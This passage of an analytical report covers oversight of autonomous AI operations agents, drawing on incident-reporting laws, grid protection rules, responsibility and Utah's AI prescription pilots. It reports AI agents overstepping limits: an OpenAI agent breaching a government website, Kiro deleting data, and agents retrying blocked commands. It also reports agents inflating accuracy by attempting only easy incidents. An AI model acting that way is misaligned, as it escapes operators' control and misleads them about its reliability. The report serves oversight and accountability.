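|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The provider of a high-risk system | The developer of a frontier model |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after becoming aware | 15 days after discovery |
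| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | Death or injury from loss of control of a model or theft of its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model's deception of its developer that materially raises such a risk |

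Fifteen days from 12 August would have been 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. But probably neither deadline would have applied, because the breach injured nobody and disrupted no essential service, and the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market. Both laws also require the report to go to a public authority in their own territory, which need not be the organisation whose server the agent entered.

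The Hugging Face attack exposed the same gap. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said the attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation. A law that requires reporting only after serious harm will miss many incidents that could help developers prevent such harm.

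Australia may go further. On 10 November its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to tell the government immediately when their models go rogue. But according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the recommendations are only that officials consider deadlines, and they create no duty yet. Britain has no such duty either, and the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in British regulation.

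### How power grids report misoperations

Power companies in North America, by contrast, have to examine whether their protective equipment acted correctly, even if nobody lost power. Texas RE's *Regional Criteria For Analysis, Mitigation and Reporting of Transmission and Generation Protection* (2018), written by the body that monitors reliability on the Texas grid, lists six categories of misoperation. Equipment can fail to disconnect a line, disconnect it too slowly or disconnect it unnecessarily, and each can happen during an electrical fault, such as a short circuit, or without one. The same categories are easy to apply to the shop.

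| Misoperation | On the grid | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to act | A breaker stays closed although its line has short-circuited | The agent leaves the faulty release running |
| Slow action | The breaker opens so late that protection on a neighbouring line operates too | The agent rolls back only after the stock service has failed as well |
| Unnecessary action during a fault elsewhere | A relay disconnects a healthy line because another line has a fault | The agent restarts the stock service because the payment service has used up the connections |
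| Unnecessary action without a fault | A relay disconnects a healthy line in normal conditions | The agent rolls back a sound release after a false alarm |

Larger automatic schemes, which may disconnect generators or customers to protect the rest of the grid, have further categories. One is for schemes that operate but do not relieve the problem, and another is for harmful side effects. The shop would need both, because a rollback can run as designed and still leave payments broken.

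After a suspect operation, the equipment's owner has 120 days to determine whether its protection system misoperated. Once it finds the cause, it has 60 days to write a plan to correct it and to assess whether its other sites need the same correction. It may instead declare, with reasons, that it can do nothing useful. An owner that reports the cause as unknown must document its investigation extensively.

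The rules on human error are especially useful for AI agents. A technician accidentally tripping a breaker during a test does not count as a misoperation, but it does count if equipment later acts wrongly because of wrong settings or a switch she left in the wrong position. By that standard, Kiro's deletion would be a misoperation caused by wrong permissions, and Amazon could not remove it from the count by calling it user error.

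The grid companies also count correct operations, so they can calculate a misoperation rate. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) explains that NERC, the North American regulator, divides misoperations by all operations of protection systems. WECC, which oversees reliability on the western grid, recorded misoperations in 53 of 1,223 operations in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3%. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* puts the rate in the region overseen by MRO at nearly 6% for 2024, the lowest in six years, and projects a similar rate for 2025.

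Relays make almost no decisions, and engineers have been improving them for decades, yet about one in twenty of their operations is still wrong. A harmless extra disconnection counts the same in this rate as the start of a blackout, and a region that investigates more carefully may report more misoperations. The rate is still far more informative than Manifold's list of 59 incidents, which can't be used to calculate one because nobody knows how many actions the agents took without incident.

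The grid's procedure is much too slow to serve as a warning, because an owner can take months to find a cause and write a plan. Owners also investigate their own equipment, and Texas RE keeps their submissions confidential. The shop could adopt the grid's categories and its count of correct actions, but set its own deadlines for telling people.

### The moral crumple zone

Investigations can still blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human in an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which is built to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. Blame falls on the nearest human, who may have had little control over what the machine did, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

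One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent the command to close the valve, whether or not the valve had closed. Because the light was out, the operators reasonably believed the valve was shut, and they made the serious mistake of cutting back the emergency cooling.

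In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board named her inattention as the probable cause, but it also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and a failure to guard against their complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

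Vasquez was partly to blame, and Uber bore some of the consequences by settling with Herzberg's family. The case still fits Elish's idea, because the only person convicted was the one assigned to watch a machine that usually required no intervention. Decades of research on monitoring had already established that people do that job badly.

### Operator, developer or approver

Suppose an engineer approves a deletion that the shop's agent proposed, and it erases genuine orders. Responsibility could lie with the engineer, the shop that operates the agent or the company that developed it.

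Some blame may belong to the approver because she had the last chance to prevent the harm. If she faces no consequences, she has less reason to read what she approves. But the threat of blame can improve her checking only to a limited extent. In the act-or-ask example, a proposed deletion had an expected harm of 50,000. If fear of blame raised her catch rate from 13.6% to 30%, it would prevent another 8,200 of that harm. The same fear might also lead her to reject sound repairs more often.

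The shop can do much more. Making the agent move suspect records instead of deleting them would have cut the expected loss to 3,500. The shop also chose the target state, the permissions and the number of requests the engineer handles in a night, and it profits from the faster repairs. These are strong reasons to hold the shop, as operator, responsible first, particularly towards customers, who know the shop and may never have heard of the developer. The shop's best defence is that it can't inspect the model, and that an update may have changed the agent's behaviour without warning.

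That defence would shift responsibility to the developer, which may see the same mistake in hundreds of shops and can correct it once for all of them, while each shop sees only its own accident. But the developer doesn't know which shops keep backups or what permissions they grant. If it had to pay for every bad configuration, it would probably restrict its agent until it was of little use to careful customers. It makes more sense to hold the developer responsible for defects it knew about or should have found, for misleading claims about what the agent can safely do, and for failing to warn customers.

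Australia is considering a criminal offence that would apply when a company's model engages in harmful conduct and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Medicare breach would be a relatively simple test case because OpenAI developed and ran the model, and nobody outside the company had approved anything.

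Compensation can follow a different rule from blame. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets an injured person claim from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of data not used for work, so the shop couldn't use it to claim for lost sales. It also gives companies a reason to keep good records, because a court must presume a product was defective if its maker fails to disclose the relevant evidence.

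The approver's share of responsibility should depend on what she was shown. If the screen showed that the command would erase 300 genuine orders and she approved it anyway, she bears some responsibility. If she saw only a line of code at three in the morning, after forty similar requests, the responsibility belongs mainly to whoever designed the screen and the night shift.

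## The evidence needed to widen or withdraw authority

Suppose the shop's agent has made 300 repairs and none has gone wrong. Before its owners let it act without approval, they want to know how high its failure rate could still be.

If the agent fails at a rate of p and each repair is an independent trial, the chance of n clean repairs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The owners can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives, for large n,

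p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean repairs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. The agent may be far better than that, but 300 repairs are too few to show it. A claim that it fails less than once in 10,000 repairs needs about 30,000 clean ones. At two repairs a day, the shop would reach 300 in five months and 30,000 in 41 years.

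One failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of repairs. The agent would then need 474 repairs instead of 300 to support the claim that it fails less than 1% of the time.

The more harm a failure does, the stronger the evidence owners need that it is rare. Suppose they will accept an average loss of 100 per repair. If a mistaken restart causes a loss of 5,000, they can accept a failure rate of 2%, and 150 restarts without a failure support a rate that low. If a wrong deletion causes a loss of 1,000,000, it must happen no more than once in 10,000 deletions. Owners can therefore use an agent's record to justify giving it authority over common, mild repairs, but they would need decades to assess a rare and drastic repair this way.

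### Why a clean record can mislead

The rule of three assumes that future faults will resemble past ones. If 290 of the 300 repairs were restarts and ten were database repairs, the 1% bound applies only to that mix. For database repairs alone, ten repairs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. The 1% bound would be a poor guide to a sale day on which most faults are in the database.

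Failures also cluster. If one bad release causes the same fault on 20 servers, the 20 repairs test a single diagnosis. Three hundred repairs from 15 such releases are closer to 15 independent trials, which puts the bound at 18%. The diagnostic model Jev is an extreme example. For each fault, it either passed all five attempts or failed all five, so its 105 attempts provided little more information than 21 would have.

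An update to the model can make the old record irrelevant. If the developer replaces the model every two months, a shop with two repairs a day never collects more than about 120 repairs on one version, and can't support a claim that the failure rate is below 2.5%. The owners can recover some of the lost evidence by running the new model on records of old incidents, but those records can't show what would have happened if the new model had chosen a different action.

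A record made under human review is harder to interpret. A record of completed repairs, like one of accepted advice, omits the mistakes the engineer caught, so it makes the agent look more reliable than it would be alone. If the owners treat her approval as proof that a proposal was right, the agent looks best when she is careless. If 5% of its proposals are wrong and she catches 13.6% of those, she will approve 99.3% of all its proposals, and approval fatigue would push that figure higher.

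The owners can avoid both errors by counting the proposals she rejects and checking results independently of her approval. They can also run the agent in shadow mode, in which it receives live data and records what it would do while engineers do the work. This shows its unaided choices but not their effects. To measure the effects, the shop has to let the agent act on a small part of the service and compare its results with the engineers' results.

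### What 22 operations systems have demonstrated

Few researchers have made that last comparison. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) classified 22 systems built on language models by the most authority each had exercised in a test, regardless of what its designers hoped it would do.

Of the 22 systems, 14 only advise. Another six choose their own queries and investigate faults, but change nothing. The other two, Nissist and Stratus, can change a system within set limits without approval for each change. None of the 22 is at the level in between, where an agent carries out a repair after a person approves it. Yet 60% of the teams in Laliberte's networking survey work in roughly that way, so the most common arrangement in practice is missing from the research.

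Zhao and colleagues also grade the evidence for each system.

| Grade | Type of evidence | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A design or proposal without a test | The design is feasible |
| E1 | Benchmarks, including deliberately introduced faults | One system is more accurate than another under test conditions |
| E2 | Past incidents from a real service, studied offline | The system copes with realistic cases, though with the benefit of hindsight |
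| E3 | A user study, shadow mode or a working deployment | People use the system |
| E4 | A controlled comparison in a live service that measures recovery and harm | The system improves results |

Twelve of the 22 have E3 evidence, but 11 of them only advise or investigate. A grade applies only to the component tested. If a company uses a tool's data collector in production but has tested its diagnoses only on old incidents, the production use doesn't count toward the diagnoses' grade.

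Nissist reads troubleshooting guides, carries out the steps its tools support and leaves the rest to an engineer. Its E3 evidence is a study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. Even if it had handled all five perfectly, its failure rate could still be as high as 45% under the exact version of the rule of three. Stratus, which undoes repairs that make matters worse, has only E1 evidence from benchmarks. Neither system has E4 evidence. A perfect score on the 17 faults of SREGym-Lite would also count only as E1.

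The one E4 result in the wider literature comes from Narya, an older system that predicts failures in cloud machines and acts to prevent them. Its developers measured its effects over 15 months in production, which was possible because Narya chooses from a small set of actions with measurable results. Zhao and colleagues expect agents to gain authority through many narrow permissions of this kind, rather than through general access to a system.

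The 22 systems are not a random sample. Zhao and colleagues searched the research literature up to August 2026 and left out claims that appeared only in marketing, so companies may have better evidence that they haven't published. Without E4 results, an owner can't rely on published research to justify letting an agent repair a live service, although the missing results don't show that agents perform badly.

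An owner who collects such evidence also has to choose what to count. Zhao and colleagues warn that an agent can appear more accurate by attempting only easy incidents. If it attempts 60 of 100 assigned incidents and repairs 57, its success rate is 95% on those it attempted but 57% on all those assigned. The first figure helps the owner decide whether to trust the agent when it acts, and the second helps determine how many engineers the shop still needs.

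### How power grids approve automatic schemes

The largest automatic schemes on power grids seldom operate, so their owners can't wait for a long operating record. A scheme that acts twice a year would need 150 years to reach 300 operations. Regulators instead rely mainly on analysis of the design.

The regulator NERC defines a remedial action scheme as one that detects predetermined conditions on the grid and automatically takes corrective action, such as disconnecting a generator or some customers. A relay that only isolates a faulty line doesn't count. For example, a scheme might disconnect a power station as soon as two particular lines fail, because the remaining line could not carry the station's output. NERC's standard PRC-012-2, *Remedial Action Schemes*, which US federal regulators approved in 2017, governs such schemes from design to retirement.

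An owner must submit a scheme's design to the reliability coordinator, which oversees the region's grid, before putting the scheme into service. The coordinator has four months to review the design unless the two agree on another schedule. The owner must then resolve every reliability problem the coordinator finds.

A functional change requires the same approval. Functional changes include any change to the conditions the scheme monitors, the actions it takes or its backup components, and any change to its logic that goes beyond correcting errors. By this standard, the shop would need a new review whenever the agent got a new model or tool, even if its name and permissions stayed the same.

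The scheme must also tolerate the failure of any single component. If a faulty part triggers the scheme needlessly, the grid must remain stable, and voltages and equipment must stay within their limits. If a part fails during a real emergency, the grid must still meet the performance requirements for that emergency. Schemes that can't cause widespread trouble are exempt from these two tests. The original MCAS, which one false sensor reading could trigger, would have been unlikely to win approval under such a rule.

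After a scheme is approved, grid planners must evaluate at least every five years whether it still solves the problem it was meant for and whether it interferes with other schemes. Owners must test most schemes at least every six years, and those with limited impact at least every twelve. A correct operation in a real emergency can count as a test.

Whenever a scheme operates, or fails to operate when it should, its owner normally has 120 days to help establish whether the conditions justified the action, whether the scheme responded as designed, whether it solved the problem and whether it had harmful side effects. Successful operations get the same analysis, which may reveal a weakness before it causes damage. If the analysis reveals a deficiency, the owner has six months to submit a plan to correct it and must then carry out the plan.

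This regime works because engineers know in advance what will trigger a scheme and what it will do. They can simulate the loss of the two lines, then simulate it again with a broken sensor. An operations agent told to "restore the service" has no complete list of faults or commands, and it may respond differently to the same fault on another day. Engineers also can't simulate its reasoning errors by disabling a part.

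The shop can apply the grid's method to the repairs it has specified in advance. A rule to roll back a payment release when failures pass 5% has a known trigger and action, so engineers can test what happens if the failure counter is wrong, the old version is missing or another agent is changing the database. They would have to run these tests far more often than every five years, because the shop's software changes every week.

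### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing a different approach, in which an AI system gains authority over patients' medicines in stages. The fault is a prescription that has run out, and the corrective action is renewing it. State and federal laws technically don't let AI programs handle prescriptions, but Utah waived those requirements for the pilot and the Food and Drug Administration signalled that it would not intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

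The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, allows Doctronic's system to renew prescriptions for 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances. The patient verifies their identity and photographs the medicine's label. The system compares the label with prescription records, asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness, and either recommends a renewal or refers the case to a physician.

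| Phase | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy |
| Three | All later patients | A sample of 5% to 10% each month |

Phase one corresponds to the second step of authority, where the machine acts once it has approval. Phase two skips the third step and goes to the fourth, where the machine acts and reports afterwards.

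Even if none of the first 250 patients received a harmful recommendation, the upper bound on the rate of harm would be 1.2%. That figure is also an average over very different medicines. The original list included vitamin E and melatonin, but also apixaban, a blood thinner, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. With little more than one patient per drug, reviewers would learn almost nothing about the safety of recommendations for flecainide, even if no patient was harmed. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, described a stricter test of 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, but the signed agreement specifies 250 patients in total.

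The conditions for moving to the next phase are vague. Doctronic must measure how often its system approves a renewal, how often physicians agree and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy without technical problems, but the agreement sets no thresholds for these measures. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two, but it doesn't give a figure either. Thresholds are hard to set before there is data, but without them officials can see the results before deciding what counts as good enough.

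### What the first results show

Doctronic's system recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases during the first five months, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate. The system referred the remaining 28% of requests to a physician. Physicians considered 69% of these referrals appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

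If 250 requests followed these rates, the system would recommend 180 renewals. The first physician would question about 16 of them, and about five would have neither physician's endorsement. Those five might not harm anyone, since a physician may want a blood test before renewing a drug that the patient could safely take for another month. Refusing a renewal can also cause harm if the patient runs out of medicine.

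The 97% figure makes the system look better than the 91% figure does because only the disagreements got a second opinion. A second physician might also have questioned some of the renewals that the first one approved. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and if they read the system's recommendation before forming a view, they may have been more inclined to agree with it. Utah's AI office has begun an independent review. It could ask some physicians to decide without seeing the recommendation, and give others a few deliberately wrong recommendations to measure how often they catch them.

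About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its system and physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to mislead the system, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. Widening the system's authority requires that evidence too, because even a small risk isn't justified if patients don't get their medicine sooner or more reliably.

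Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overly cautious referrals. That may help patients, but it would also change the system whose record the state is assessing. The agreement defines its phases by number of patients and does not restart the count after such a change. The grid's standard would require a new review for a change to the logic that went beyond correcting an error.

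### The medical objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board said it had learned of the pilot only after it began. Officials refused the next day, saying that a physician still reviewed every renewal and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The physician's review answers the objection to phase one but not to later phases, when the physician will no longer check renewals in advance.

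Some objections are about what the system might miss. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash when asking for a renewal. A clinician has to judge whether the drug caused it. The agreement between Doctronic's system and its reviewers is weak evidence that the system would catch such problems, because the reviewers assessed the information it had gathered. If the system didn't ask about a rash, the reviewers might not have known to ask either. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), Utah's AI office considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records, and compared this with the information doctors normally have when they renew a prescription.

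Phase three would make such mistakes harder to find. Suppose the system handles 1,000 renewals a month and a change makes ten of them harmful. The chance of including at least one of the ten is 40% with a 5% sample and 65% with a 10% sample. The reviewing physician would still have to recognise the mistake. Reports from patients and pharmacists may reveal it sooner, so the state should investigate those reports even when the monthly sample shows no harmful renewals.

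The pilot was still in phase one after seven months. In October 2026, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) described a physician approving every renewal, although its results covered only the first five months. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state kept the programme after the board's protest but dropped two drugs from its list. The agreement, whose first year ended in late October, allows one extension of up to 12 months. It is unclear whether the state has granted one.

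A newer Utah pilot applies some of the lessons. Since 5 October 2026, Nolla Health's AI system has prescribed acne creams and gels to patients who may never have used them. It has more freedom than Doctronic's system because it selects the treatment, but it can choose only from eight medicines whose likely side effects are redness, dryness or peeling. Physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued, review those for the next 400 weekly after they are issued, and then check at least 10% each month. Even if there are no failures among the first 100 patients, the true failure rate could still be 3%, which is easier to accept for a skin cream than for a blood thinner. Nolla met the licensing board before the pilot began, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. The company must also report adverse events to the state within 24 hours, according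 to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

### When to withdraw authority

Zhao and colleagues treat an agent's promotion as a reversible decision that owners should reconsider when the evidence behind it no longer applies. Owners can decide in advance which events will reduce the agent's authority and by how much.

| Trigger | What the shop would observe | Response |
|---|---|---|
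| A changed model | A new version, tool or set of instructions | Return to shadow mode, then repeat the old incidents and a small live trial |
| Unfamiliar conditions | A fault outside the approved list, a new database or unusually heavy traffic | Require approval for the affected repairs |
| A near miss | A wrong repair that a limit, an engineer or luck made harmless | Suspend that type of repair until somebody finds the cause |
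| Falling review quality | Engineers approve more planted mistakes or spend less time on each request | Narrow the agent's permissions and relieve the reviewers |
| Repeated blocked actions | The agent keeps trying commands that its limits forbid | Stop the task and call an engineer |

Withdrawing authority should take less evidence than granting it. Suppose the owners promoted an agent because its failure rate seemed to be below 1%. Three failures in its next 50 repairs would be strong evidence that the rate had risen, because at a rate of 1%, three or more would occur only about 1.4% of the time. But the shop would have to suffer all three failures to get that evidence.

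The owners can compare the cost of a suspension with the harm it might prevent. In the act-or-ask example, asking for approval cost an average of 4,850 per repair. At two such repairs a day, a week's suspension would cost about 68,000, while one wrong deletion costs 1,000,000. The suspension is worthwhile if it has more than about a 7% chance of preventing a wrong deletion. For a harmless restart, the owners could reasonably wait for more failures before suspending authority.

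Near misses need separate attention because a simple count of results includes them as successes. The faulty Lion Air aircraft landed safely before Flight 610, and such a count would have included that landing as a success. If the shop's agent tries to delete genuine orders and the database blocks the deletion, no customer suffers, but the attempt is evidence about what the agent would do with broader permissions. The owners should count the attempt as a failure when they consider granting those permissions.

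Blocked actions don't always mean the agent is at fault. Anthropic's permission classifier blocked many safe actions in Ji and colleagues' tests, and a badly written limit could do the same in the shop. An engineer should therefore find out whether the agent or the limit was wrong, but she can do that after the agent has stopped. Claude Code's limit on consecutive blocked actions works this way, because it applies whatever the cause.

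When reviewers become less careful, the owners lose a protection they were relying on, and the agent's approval rate becomes weaker evidence of its accuracy, even if the agent has not changed. The owners can limit the agent to repairs that are easy to undo until the rate at which reviewers catch errors recovers.

Software can reduce the agent's permissions automatically when one of these events occurs, because a manager pleased with faster repairs may put off the suspension. A named person should decide whether to restore them. The shop also needs people who can take the work back. If it has dismissed its night engineers, or they haven't repaired a fault by hand for a year, suspending the agent will leave faults unrepaired until morning. The owners should include the cost of keeping those engineers in practice when they calculate what they save by letting the agent act alone.
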